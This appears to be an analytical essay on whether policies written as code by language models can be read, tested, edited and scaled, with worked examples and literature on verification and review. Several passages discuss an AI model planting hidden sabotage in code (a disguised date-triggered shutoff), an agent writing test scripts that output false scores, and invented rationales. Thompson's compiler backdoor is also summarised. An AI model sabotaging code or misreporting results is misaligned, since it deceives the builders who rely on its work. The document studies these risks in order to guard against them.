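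Besides the stray comment about "bravery", the poker program opens with a description of the whole strategy as a single parameter of that name, which the code does not contain. The description may be left over from an earlier version. The poker prompt asks the model to edit the program in blocks that each replace at most four existing lines, so a model can easily rewrite the strategy and leave the old description in place.

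Another comment in the same program hides an arithmetic mistake. It describes "uniform weights" for the cards the opponent may hold, but the code stores one weight for each rank instead of one for each card. Suppose the program holds a king and nobody has acted. The unseen cards are two jacks, two queens and one king, so the probability that the opponent has a king is 20%, but the program starts with one third. This mistake would make a good fault-finding task, because the program runs without errors and still had the highest average return of the poker policies.

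In the Rock-Paper-Scissors program, a comment calls the function `meta_imitation` the "most critical expert". The function finds which of five prediction methods is working best and assumes that the opponent is using the same one. But when the best method is `reactive`, the function looks up `('ROCK',)` in a table whose keys are strings like `'ROCK'`, so it finds nothing and casts no vote. The other predictors still vote, which makes the fault hard to notice by watching the program play.

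*Scheduling That Speaks* leaves user studies to future work but suggests an automatic check for explanations written by a language model. An explanation may mention only concepts that appear in the program, and it must match the code on whether each term raises or lowers the result. Applied to comments, the check would flag "bravery" but probably miss the other faults, because the comments with those faults refer to things that exist in the code.

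A stronger check is to turn each comment into a test. For the lander, the test would start with a level craft at a height of 0.8, falling at 0.5, and require all engines to stay off. A builder can also measure how comments affect readers by giving half of them a copy without comments. If the readers with comments answer faster but make more mistakes, the comments are harmful.

### Changing one rule

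Gumin and colleagues say a main reason to write game characters as programs is that a designer can edit one rule without retraining a network. They did not test this with designers. Their measurements suggest that the search method affects how much there is to read. The largest expressions from pure enumeration had between 10 and 30 elements, depending on the game, while those from the coding agent working alone had between 25 and 163.

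People have edited some of these programs successfully. Kohler and colleagues report that people can edit their tree programs to correct unwanted strategies in Atari games. Bosio and Mueller added two lines to the ball-in-cup controller and tested the change over 10,000 episodes, but they were researchers who had studied the program closely. A designer who sees a program for the first time may find editing harder.

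Suppose a designer wants the lander to save fuel by falling faster at high altitude, and changes the first limit from −1.0 to −1.5. In the published excerpt, this has no effect when the craft is level, because the last block still fires the engine at 0.2. The designer then finds the fault and puts the last block under an `else`. The craft now falls freely until it reaches a speed of 1.5, and may enter the middle phase at three times that phase's limit, with less height left to slow down. The search chose the lower limits while the program was braking early, so they may be wrong for the new descent, and correcting an obvious mistake could cause crashes.

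Three kinds of test would catch these problems:

- **A test of the request.** Put a level craft at a height of 0.8, falling at 1.2, and check that the engines stay off. This catches the first edit, which had no effect.
- **A comparison of old and new actions.** Run both versions on the same recorded observations and list every difference. The designer asked for a change only above 0.6 and only for speeds between 1.0 and 1.5. The added `else` would produce many differences outside that range.
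- **Full episodes on new seeds.** Compare the average return, the worst return and the landing speed. The recorded observations come from the old program, which braked early, so they may contain no fast descents.

Comparing a program before and after an edit is harder when the program has memory. In the Rock-Paper-Scissors program, changing the voting power from 5 to 2 is a one-digit edit that affects every vote in the match. A predictor with a score of 10 would outweigh one with a score of 5 by 4 to 1 instead of 32 to 1. A single observation does not determine what the program will do, so the builder has to replay whole matches with the same opponent moves and random seed to compare the two versions.

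## Whether code inherits the opacity of the model that wrote it

A reader may be able to predict every action of a program, and edit it safely, without knowing why it contains the number 0.5. The language model that chose the number has billions of weights that nobody can interpret, so some people suspect that its programs are black boxes too. That suspicion combines four questions:

- What does the program do?
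- Why did its author write it this way?
- Did the author have some aim other than the builder's?
- How will the program behave in states that nobody has tested?

The pendulum controller of Bosio and Mueller is short enough to test the arguments on:

```python
def policy(obs):
    cosine, sine, velocity = obs
    x = np.arctan2(-sine, cosine)
    if abs(x) >= 0.5:
        return np.sign(velocity)
    return 5 * x - 0.9 * velocity
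```

`x` is the pendulum's tilt from upright with the sign reversed. The simulator limits the motor command to between −1 and 1. Nothing in the program explains the numbers 0.5, 5 and 0.9.

### Opaque to whom, and about what

Paul Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008) gives the standard definition of opacity for computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that bear on what we can know from it. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Opacity therefore depends on the person and the time. For example, the controller is opaque to someone who has never seen `arctan2`, but stops being opaque once they look the function up.

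Humphreys defines opacity for processes, and a code policy involves two. The model writes the program, and later the program runs. Anyone with a calculator can follow a run of the six-line controller, though no human can follow the billions of calculations the model made to write it. So whether the code inherits the model's opacity depends on whether we need to know anything about the writing process to judge the run.

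Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, divides transparency into three kinds, each of which can exist without the others:

- **Functional transparency** is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. The controller adds energy until the pendulum is near the top, then balances it.
- **Structural transparency** is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm, such as why pushing in the direction of `np.sign(velocity)` adds energy.
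- **Run transparency** is knowing what happened in one particular run, including the hardware and the input data. If someone wired the velocity sensor backwards, the same code would slow the swing instead of building it up.

For code to be structurally transparent, a reader has to understand how the lines together produce the result, not just be able to read each one. Tracing one decision is not enough either, because, as Creel points out, the only path a reader can follow might be the one that leads straight to an error message.

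### The case against inheritance

An interpreter runs a program the same way no matter who or what wrote it. If an engineer, a language model and a random text generator all produced these six lines, the three copies would return the same command for every observation.

Mathematicians check a proof by asking whether each line follows from earlier ones, and they do not need to know how the author thought of it. Programmers can likewise test the machine code that a compiler produces without knowing why the compiler arranged it that way.

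Human programmers are opaque too, since nobody can read their brains. If an opaque author were enough to make code opaque, all human-written code would be opaque, yet engineers maintain programs whose authors left years ago without recording their reasons.

Bosio and Mueller make this case for control policies. Their method uses the black box only to design the policy, so every component that runs afterwards can be inspected. Guo and colleagues add that people can formally verify such policies, which means proving that a property holds for every possible input, not only the tested ones.

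A very short proof of this kind shows that the pendulum controller never pushes a motionless pendulum further over when it is within 0.5 radians of upright. With a velocity of 0, the command is 5x, and x has the opposite sign to the tilt, so the motor pushes back towards upright at every angle in that range. The proof uses no facts about the language model.

### The case for inheritance

An engineer who designs a controller can usually explain how its numbers follow from the pendulum's weight and the motor's strength, so someone who later fits a stronger motor can repeat the calculation. The language model supplied its numbers without that calculation, so that person does not know which ones to change.

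There may not even be a full reason to find. The model gives every possible next token i a score xᵢ, and Bosio and Mueller's system then draws one at random with probability

pᵢ = e^(xᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ/T),

where T was set to 1. If "5" had a score of 3 and "4" a score of 2 (invented values), "5" would be 2.7 times as likely, but "4" would still come up often. The system also discouraged the model from repeating its last 15 tokens, so the choice of a digit could depend on which digits had just appeared.

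The search then kept this program out of about 10,000 because it scored well. The prompts asked the model to improve on earlier programs but never to justify a number. Creel gives genetic programming, an older method that mutates and recombines programs, as an example of lost functional transparency. Nobody designs the resulting algorithms, and they are often long and unintuitive. Hu and colleagues also evolved a pendulum policy, and they list its greater "logical complexity" among its improvements over the starting program, though a reader might not consider that an improvement.

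Searches driven by scores also tend to accumulate what Creel calls kludges, local fixes that make a program work but have no principled basis. The Breakout controller in *Learning Beyond Gradients* may contain one. The paddle's movement is presumably delayed throughout the game, but the program corrects for the delay only after 432 points and only when the ball is low on the screen. The experiment notes do not explain these limits.

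Where notes do give reasons, the model that wrote the code may have invented them. Codex wrote both the Breakout controller and the experiment reports. A builder can check the reported scores by rerunning the program, but can't confirm that way that Codex made a change for the reason it gave. If someone later asks a model why it chose 0.5, its answer is new text that may fit the code without describing how the number arose.

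A capable author could also deliberately write code that misleads its readers. For example, a long controller might include a check labelled "sensor faults" that actually switches the motor off on a certain date. Language models can write harmful code that passes automatic checks, as Gallego's game exploits showed. Researchers are studying how well reviewers detect flaws that a model has planted in its code.

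### Trojan horses that leave no trace in the source

Even a perfect reader of source code can miss an attack that lies outside the source. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) describes an attack he planted in a compiler, the program that translates source code into the binary code a machine runs. The C compiler was itself written in C, so an existing compiler binary had to compile each new version.

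Thompson first shows that a binary can contain information that is missing from its source. To make the compiler read `\v` as a vertical tab, a programmer writes the tab's code number, 11, into the compiler's source and compiles it. The source can then define `\v` as `\v`, because the binary already contains the number.

The attack uses the same effect:

1. Add code to the compiler that recognises the login program of the Unix operating system and makes it accept a secret password.
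2. Add more code that recognises the compiler itself and inserts both additions into it.
3. Compile this version, install the binary, and delete both additions from the source.

Recompiling the clean source with this binary restores both additions. Thompson concludes that no amount of checking source code protects people who run untrusted code.

This conclusion is narrow. Thompson acknowledges that even a casual reader would have noticed the first addition if it had stayed in the compiler's source. His attack worked because the tools that processed the source were corrupt, whereas a language model that writes only a policy does not control the Python interpreter. His moral also applies to code written by people, since he was a human programmer himself.

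A coding agent may control more than the policy. In the Breakout project, Codex also wrote the detectors and kept the experiment records. A short policy that looks legitimate could import a helper function from a file that nobody reads, or a test script could output false scores. The final evaluation should therefore run on a clean installation that the agent never had access to, using test code that someone else wrote.

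Watching a program's behaviour can reveal what its source code does not show. According to *Trusting Trust*, a page of notes on Thompson's lecture, a colleague discovered the attack because the compiler's binary grew by one byte each time it compiled itself.

### What the pendulum controller leaves open

Reading the six lines reveals a fault that random tests would almost certainly miss. If the pendulum starts at rest, hanging straight down, its velocity is 0. `np.sign(0)` is also 0, so the motor does nothing and the pendulum never moves. Any other starting angle avoids the problem because gravity sets the pendulum moving. A physical pendulum normally starts at rest, so noise in the velocity sensor might be the only thing that starts it moving.

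Reading the code alongside some physics also shows that a gain of 5 is too small to overcome gravity. Bosio and Mueller give the motor's greatest torque as one sixth of what it would take to lift the pendulum from horizontal. At a small tilt of 0.06 radians from upright, gravity's torque is about 0.06 of its value at horizontal. The controller responds with 5 × 0.06 = 0.3 of the motor's full torque, which is 0.3/6 = 0.05 of that value. This response is too weak by a sixth, and the same holds at every small tilt, so the gain would have to be more than 6.

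According to these figures, the controller cannot hold the pendulum upright. With the published length and damping, a small tilt would double about every 0.9 seconds. Yet Bosio and Mueller present the program as a solution to the task, so the published ratio may be only approximate. If the motor could supply slightly more than a fifth of the lifting torque, a gain of 5 would be just enough. A plot of the angle from one simulated run would show whether the pendulum stays upright. A later study tuned a similar controller by numerical search, which raised the gain to 9.4. That is enough even if the published ratio is exact.

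The number 0.5 is harder to explain. The reward adds an extra point for every step that the pendulum spends within 0.5 radians of upright, which suggests that the model copied the number from there. But the sample prompt that Bosio and Mueller published does not include the reward. The model may have picked 0.5 because it is a round number, and the search may have kept it because it led to higher rewards.

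The builder can test part of this explanation by moving the reward's boundary from 0.5 to 0.3 and measuring which switching angle now scores best. If the best angle moves too, the reward explains why the search kept 0.5, though not why the model wrote it. That is enough for most purposes, because the builder then knows that the switching angle may need to change if the reward does.

The code that fails to start a motionless pendulum would be identical whether the model that wrote it made a mistake or sabotaged it, so only knowledge of the model could show which happened. The repair would also be the same, which is to push in a fixed direction when the velocity is 0. If the failure was a mistake, the builder could make that repair and carry on, but if it was sabotage, they would also have to suspect every other program from the same model.

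### Asking another model for the reason

A builder who cannot explain a line may ask a language model to explain it, but the explanation may describe what such code usually does rather than what this line does. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) describes a language model that was told to simulate a short Java program as a compiler would. The program calculates the number of ways to choose two things from three. The model instead recognised the method's name, `binomialCoefficient`, and applied the mathematical formula. If the program had contained a mistake, this shortcut would still have given the intended answer.

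Having a model explain code that it or a similar model wrote is a circular check. Both models learned from much the same text, so an assumption that caused a mistake in the code may also cause the explainer to miss it. The explanation would be even less reliable if it came from a model that had written the code to mislead readers.

People can also explain code wrongly, as the apparently missing minus sign in Bosio and Mueller's formula shows.

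Creel discusses a similar limit in LIME, a method that explains a neural network's individual decisions by fitting a simpler model to the network's behaviour around each one. For a medical diagnosis, LIME might list sneezing and a headache as reasons for "flu", although the network never used such a list. The explanation can still reveal a strange correlation, such as one between toe injuries and short-sightedness.

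With a code policy, the builder can go further and check each claim in the explanation against the program and its environment. A model might give any of these reasons for the controller's 0.5:

- "Within this angle the motor is strong enough to hold the pendulum." This is false. With a sixth of the lifting torque, the motor can hold a motionless pendulum only up to about 0.17 radians.
- "Within this angle the sine is close to the angle itself, so simple feedback works." The first half is true to within about 4%, but a simulation has to test the second.
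- "The reward pays extra within this angle." This is true, and moving the reward's boundary would show whether it matters.

The model explaining the code resembles the one that wrote it, but this does no harm here because its explanations are checked with arithmetic or the simulator. Bashir and colleagues' LINT score also avoids a purely circular check, because it depends on how the rebuilt program behaves. None of these checks shows why the model wrote 0.5.

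### When the author matters

For a program as small as the pendulum controller, it hardly matters who or what wrote it. The command depends only on the angle and the velocity, so a builder could calculate it for every combination of 1,000 angles and 1,000 velocities in about ten seconds, at 10 microseconds per command. A running robot such as HalfCheetah has 17 observations. Ten values of each would give 10¹⁷ combinations, which would take about 32,000 years at the same speed. The builder then has to rely on understanding the program's structure, and a hidden rule is easier to miss.

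A program's length is only a rough guide to how hard it is to understand. *Learning Beyond Gradients* argues that a 500-line policy with clear modules, tests and logs may be easier to maintain than an 80-line policy in which every line affects every other. The parts of a modular program can also be small enough to check one at a time.

Test results are weaker evidence about a program if its author may be hostile. Enough random test episodes will usually reveal an honest mistake unless it is very rare, but they will not reveal a planted fault set to trigger on a date after the tests. A builder who suspects sabotage therefore also has to read every line, including the helper functions, and delete whatever nobody can justify.

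Independent checks can replace much of the trust in a program's author. Creel describes how scientists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same calculation with two standard cosmology packages, written in different programming languages. The comparison exposed coding errors that the field had not known about. To check a policy in a similar way, someone who has not seen the program could write a second version from a plain description of what it should do. The builder would then run both on the same observations and investigate every difference.

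These checks apply only to the parts written as code. If a camera and a neural detector supplied the pendulum's angle, the six lines would be just as readable, and the proof that the motor pushes a motionless pendulum back towards upright would still hold for the angle the detector reports. But if the detector reported a tilt to the left when the pendulum leaned right, the motor would push it over.

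## Whether code policies can grow into inspectable autonomous agents

Most of the programs so far, like the pendulum controller, do one job each. In autonomous agents that carry out long and varied tasks, a language model usually chooses every action, so nobody can read in advance what the agent will do. With code policies, the language model could instead do all its work before deployment, writing fixed code that the agent then runs. People could read and test that code and keep it in numbered versions. If version 12 failed, the builder could go back to version 11, then replay the failure and look for the responsible line.

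### Sixteen text games without a language model

In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) tested code policies on games played through text. They started with a simpler problem: language models often break the rules. In one chess competition, illegal moves caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses. Lou and colleagues had Flash write a program that checks its moves, and then one that chooses the moves itself.

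The search keeps a tree of programs, and Flash revises one at a time using error messages and rewards. A program that makes an illegal move scores 0. Otherwise its score is

H = 0.5 + 0.5r,

where r is the reward, from 0 to 1. A program that plays legally but earns nothing therefore scores 0.5, so the search gets credit for learning the rules before it learns to play well. It took 89 rounds per game on average.

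Lou and colleagues compared the finished programs with GPT-5.2-High, a larger model that chose every move itself, on 16 one-player games. The programs won three games, tied eight and lost five. In all eight ties both sides had the maximum reward of 1, so those games were too easy to separate them. These are the other eight:

| Game | Program | GPT-5.2-High |
|---|---|---|
| Peg Jump | 1.000 | 0.429 |
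| Fifteen Puzzle | 0.597 | 0.183 |
| 2048 | 0.912 | 0.745 |
| Sokoban | 0.850 | 0.867 |
| Secretary | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Minesweeper | 0.940 | 1.000 |
| Blackjack | 0.410 | 0.480 |
| Bandit | 0.459 | 1.000 |

The programs had a higher average reward than GPT-5.2-High, 0.870 compared with 0.844, but only because of Peg Jump. Without that game, GPT-5.2-High leads 0.872 to 0.861. GPT-5.2-High also played each game only five times, so several of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

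The difference in running cost is much clearer. The programs cost almost nothing to run, while 240 plays with GPT-5.2, at two levels of reasoning, cost about $640, or $2.70 each. Searching for the programs also costs money, but only once.

Anyone who reads the Minesweeper program's code can predict one of its failures before it happens. When the program has to guess, it estimates the risk of cells far from any clue by assuming that the board has 10 mines, and a comment explains this assumption. If 40 cells are unknown and the program has located two mines, it puts the risk at 8/40, or 20%. On a board with 20 mines, the risk would be 18/40, or 45%, and the program would choose these cells too often.

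However, these are 16 separate programs, and a new game would need another search. Lou and colleagues hope to build a library of reusable code, but they have not shown that one program can handle games it was not written for.

### Opponents and code world models

Lou and colleagues left two-player games out of this test because they consider them much harder. A good move depends on what the opponent will do, so strong play often requires working through possible moves and replies during the game. A program could do this, but it would need its own copy of the game's rules, which is hard to write for text games. Murphy (2026), in *Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making*, adds that opponents change, so a fixed policy that beats one may lose to the next.

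Fixed programs can still do well against opponents, as they did in Leduc poker and in the university programming contest. But Leduc poker has only six cards, and the contest opponents were also programs.

Another approach is to have the language model write the rules and leave the moves to a planner. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) introduced the term "code world model" for a program of this kind. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, extended the idea to games with hidden cards and chance:

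1. The agent plays a few games at random and records them.
2. A language model reads the rules and the recordings and writes functions that list the legal moves, update the game after a move, and give the final scores.
3. The system turns every recorded step into a test. The model corrects the program until it passes all the tests or the budget runs out.
4. During play, Monte Carlo tree search uses the program to play out many possible continuations, spending more of them on moves that have done well so far, and then chooses a move.

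For card games, the model also writes a function that proposes hidden cards consistent with what the player has seen. The tests can check that a proposed deal is possible, but not that the function proposes each deal as often as it should.

This agent matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly in nine of ten games, four of which were new. Murphy, who worked on both projects, describes gin rummy as "just too hard" for the method. If even the recordings don't show the hidden cards, the method needs hundreds of attempts to get the code right. These results come from 2025 models, so newer models may need fewer attempts.

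With a code world model, a person can read the game's rules but not the reasons for a move. They can check how the program scores a hand and rerun the search to see how often each move won. But the search chooses a move by simulating hundreds of games, too many for anyone to work through manually.

### Passing every test and still losing

*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a planner can use such a program without training if the program's rules are correct. Passing the tests does not guarantee that the rules are correct. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) added a tie-break rule to a small board game. The rule decided 2.5% of games between random players but about half of the games between competent ones.

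A program without the rule could pass every test drawn from random games, and it was right about more than 98% of the positions its planner visited. But a planner using an equivalent program won only 40.4% of 4,800 games against a planner with the correct rules, compared with 49.5% when both planners had the correct rules.

Aguilar Martín gives a formula for the expected harm from a rule that the tests may miss:

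danger = play cost × (1 − rarity)ᴺ

The play cost is the loss in win rate, here 0.091. Rarity is the chance that the rule matters in a random game, and N is the number of random games tested. With 20 games, the tests miss the tie-break 60% of the time, so the danger is 0.055. With 200 games, the danger is below 0.001. But if the rule mattered in only one random game in 1,000, then 200 games would miss it 82% of the time, and the danger would be 0.075.

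More examples did not help, because the model translated the rules it was given and did not infer the missing one. Someone who knows the game might notice the omission by reading the code, but comparing the code with its written specification would not reveal it, because the specification lacked the rule too.

Better tests can find such faults. Aguilar Martín built another game to hide a wrong belief about the opponent's situation. Testing on 2,000 random games did not reveal the fault, but replacing one of them with a game played by a competent planner did.

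### Can a coding agent maintain thousands of rules?

A larger agent would need far more rules than one that plays a board game. Engineers tried building large rule systems by hand long before language models, and *Learning Beyond Gradients* argues that the main trouble was maintenance. Engineers would add a rule for one case and break another, and eventually nobody dared to delete anything. Coding agents can read the failures, edit the rules and rerun the tests with little effort, so Weng expects that many rules that once took too much work to maintain are now worth keeping.

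Weng uses the term "coupling complexity" for the number of interdependent states, rules, tests and past constraints that one update must take into account. For example, if 40 rules can all affect each other, 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs might conflict. If the builder divides the rules into four modules of ten, each module has 45 pairs and there are six connections between modules, for a total of 186.

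Weng hypothesizes that an agent can manage more coupling complexity if it has a stronger model, clearer feedback, and better tests and records. Weng also hypothesizes that a system that only adds rules will eventually exceed any limit, so the agent must keep merging its patches into simpler code. Weng does not measure coupling complexity, but the coding agents' weaker results in the contest games with long rules are consistent with a limit.

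Weng also expects code to fall short in complex perception and in generalising over long tasks. Weng cites the memorised route in Montezuma's Revenge as one example of why plain if-statements are not enough. Longer tasks may need reusable sequences of actions, memory, and ways to resume a failed search. For robots, Weng would divide the code into layers for joints, limbs, balance and tasks, and have a language model keep revising it.

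This differs from the original hope of an agent made of fixed code. Each version can stay fixed while it runs, but someone has to check every revision.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) gives a reason to doubt that rules will scale. Sutton argues that building human knowledge into AI systems helps at first, but that search and learning eventually overtake it because they keep improving with more computation, as happened in chess, Go and speech recognition. A system of thousands of readable rules closely resembles the knowledge-based systems that were overtaken in those fields.

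Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill reply that a language model is itself a product of large-scale learning and draws on far more knowledge than any single designer could supply. They concede that the human biases in that knowledge may keep the policies it writes from greatly surpassing human ability.

Their reply explains why a designer no longer has to supply the knowledge, but the finished policy may still be a fixed set of rules that gains nothing from more computation. Weng's program for the four-legged Ant stopped improving with written rules alone, and improved again only after Codex added a planner. If the program is correct, Lehrach and colleagues expect their agent to approach optimal play as the planner gets more time. Code that searches therefore fits Sutton's argument better than code made only of rules, but its decisions are harder to follow.

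### Writing faster than people can read

Even if coding agents can maintain a very large policy, people may not be able to keep up with reading it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) they merged. The company did not reach the target until the tenth month, by which time it labelled about 90% of the changes as AI-authored.

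| | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment.

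The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that the measure misses undetected defects and code that is hard to maintain. It is also weak evidence of whether anyone at the company still understands the code.

Open-source AI projects show a weaker version of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people typically reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8 percentage points, although the gap disappears after weighting by contributor. One company, StrongDM, has given up human review altogether and instructs its coding agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans" (quoted in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 2026).

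### Half a million lines in 11 days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) shows how far automated review can go. It describes using Claude to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig into Rust. About 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the translation of 535,496 lines took 11 days. At least two other copies reviewed each change, seeing only the change itself and looking for reasons it was wrong. The work would have cost about $165,000 at public prices.

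Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, so outside evidence is useful. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in the released version of Claude Code, which suggests that the new Bun is running on very many computers.

The translation added about a million lines. Sumner checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences from the original, and read a lot of the new code beside the old version. At an assumed 200 lines an hour, reading all the new code would take one person about two and a half years.

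The new version passed the whole test suite, with over a million checks on each of the three main operating systems, but users and developers later found 19 regressions. One came from a limit on stored filenames, which had dropped from 8.4 million to about 270,000. A code comment described the number that set this limit as a placeholder, so the fault was visible in the code, but it remained until real projects hit the limit.

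Another regression would have been hard to spot even for a careful reader. The old and new lines looked almost identical, and both updated a list inside a check. But the new line used a kind of check that Rust removes from release builds, so the update was removed too. The builds that developers use for testing still worked.

Translation is also easier to verify than a new agent's behaviour. Sumner had a working original to compare with and a large test suite that did not depend on the programming language. Someone building an agent for a new task usually has neither.

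### Inspecting code that nobody has read

A code policy with a million unread lines is inspectable only in the sense that someone could look at any part of it. This still helps after a failure, because a builder can trace the lines that ran, find the version that introduced the fault, and repair it without retraining anything. But someone deciding whether to deploy the agent needs assurance before it runs.

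Modules can provide some of this assurance if each one is limited in what it may do. Suppose only one short module can send commands to a robot's motors, and it enforces a speed limit. A person who reads that module and checks that no other part can reach the motors directly can know that the limit holds, whatever the rest of the code does.

The move checkers of Lou and colleagues similarly use readable code to restrict a language model that nobody can read. In separate test runs, the checkers judged moves correctly in all 145 games. But when Flash played Fifteen Puzzle with its checker, 3.4% of its moves were still illegal, so such checks also need testing in real use. Blocking bad actions also doesn't ensure that the remaining actions are good.

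Automated readers can cover far more code than people can. In the Bun project, they caught memory errors in code that compiled and looked plausible. But they may miss the same kinds of faults as the model that wrote the code, so a builder should measure how many planted faults they find before relying on them. People can then spend their time on the tests, the modules that set limits, and a random sample of the rest.

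### Results that would settle the question

Nobody has yet shown a code policy that works as a large, general agent and that people can inspect at that size. These experiments would give evidence either way:

- **New tasks.** Freeze a library of policies and try it on games that its authors never saw, without calling a language model. Good returns would count for scaling. If every game needs a new program, the approach produces many small controllers instead of one agent.
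- **Strong opponents.** Test fixed programs on large games with hidden information, such as gin rummy, against opponents that the search never used. Success only when a language model chooses the moves would count against code policies.
- **Growth.** Let a coding agent extend one policy through hundreds of revisions, and record the tokens spent per useful change and the number of old tests that each change breaks. Both should stay roughly level as the code grows tenfold. If they climb steadily, the system is reaching the limit that Weng describes.
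- **More computation.** Double the search budget several times for both the code policy and a neural agent. Sutton's argument predicts that the neural agent will keep improving after the written rules level off.
- **Inspection.** Plant faults in a policy of 50,000 lines, including some that no test covers, and give people who did not write it a week and any automated tools they want. If they find most of the faults, large code policies are inspectable in practice. If they do no better than people who only watch recordings of the agent, the readable source has added little.
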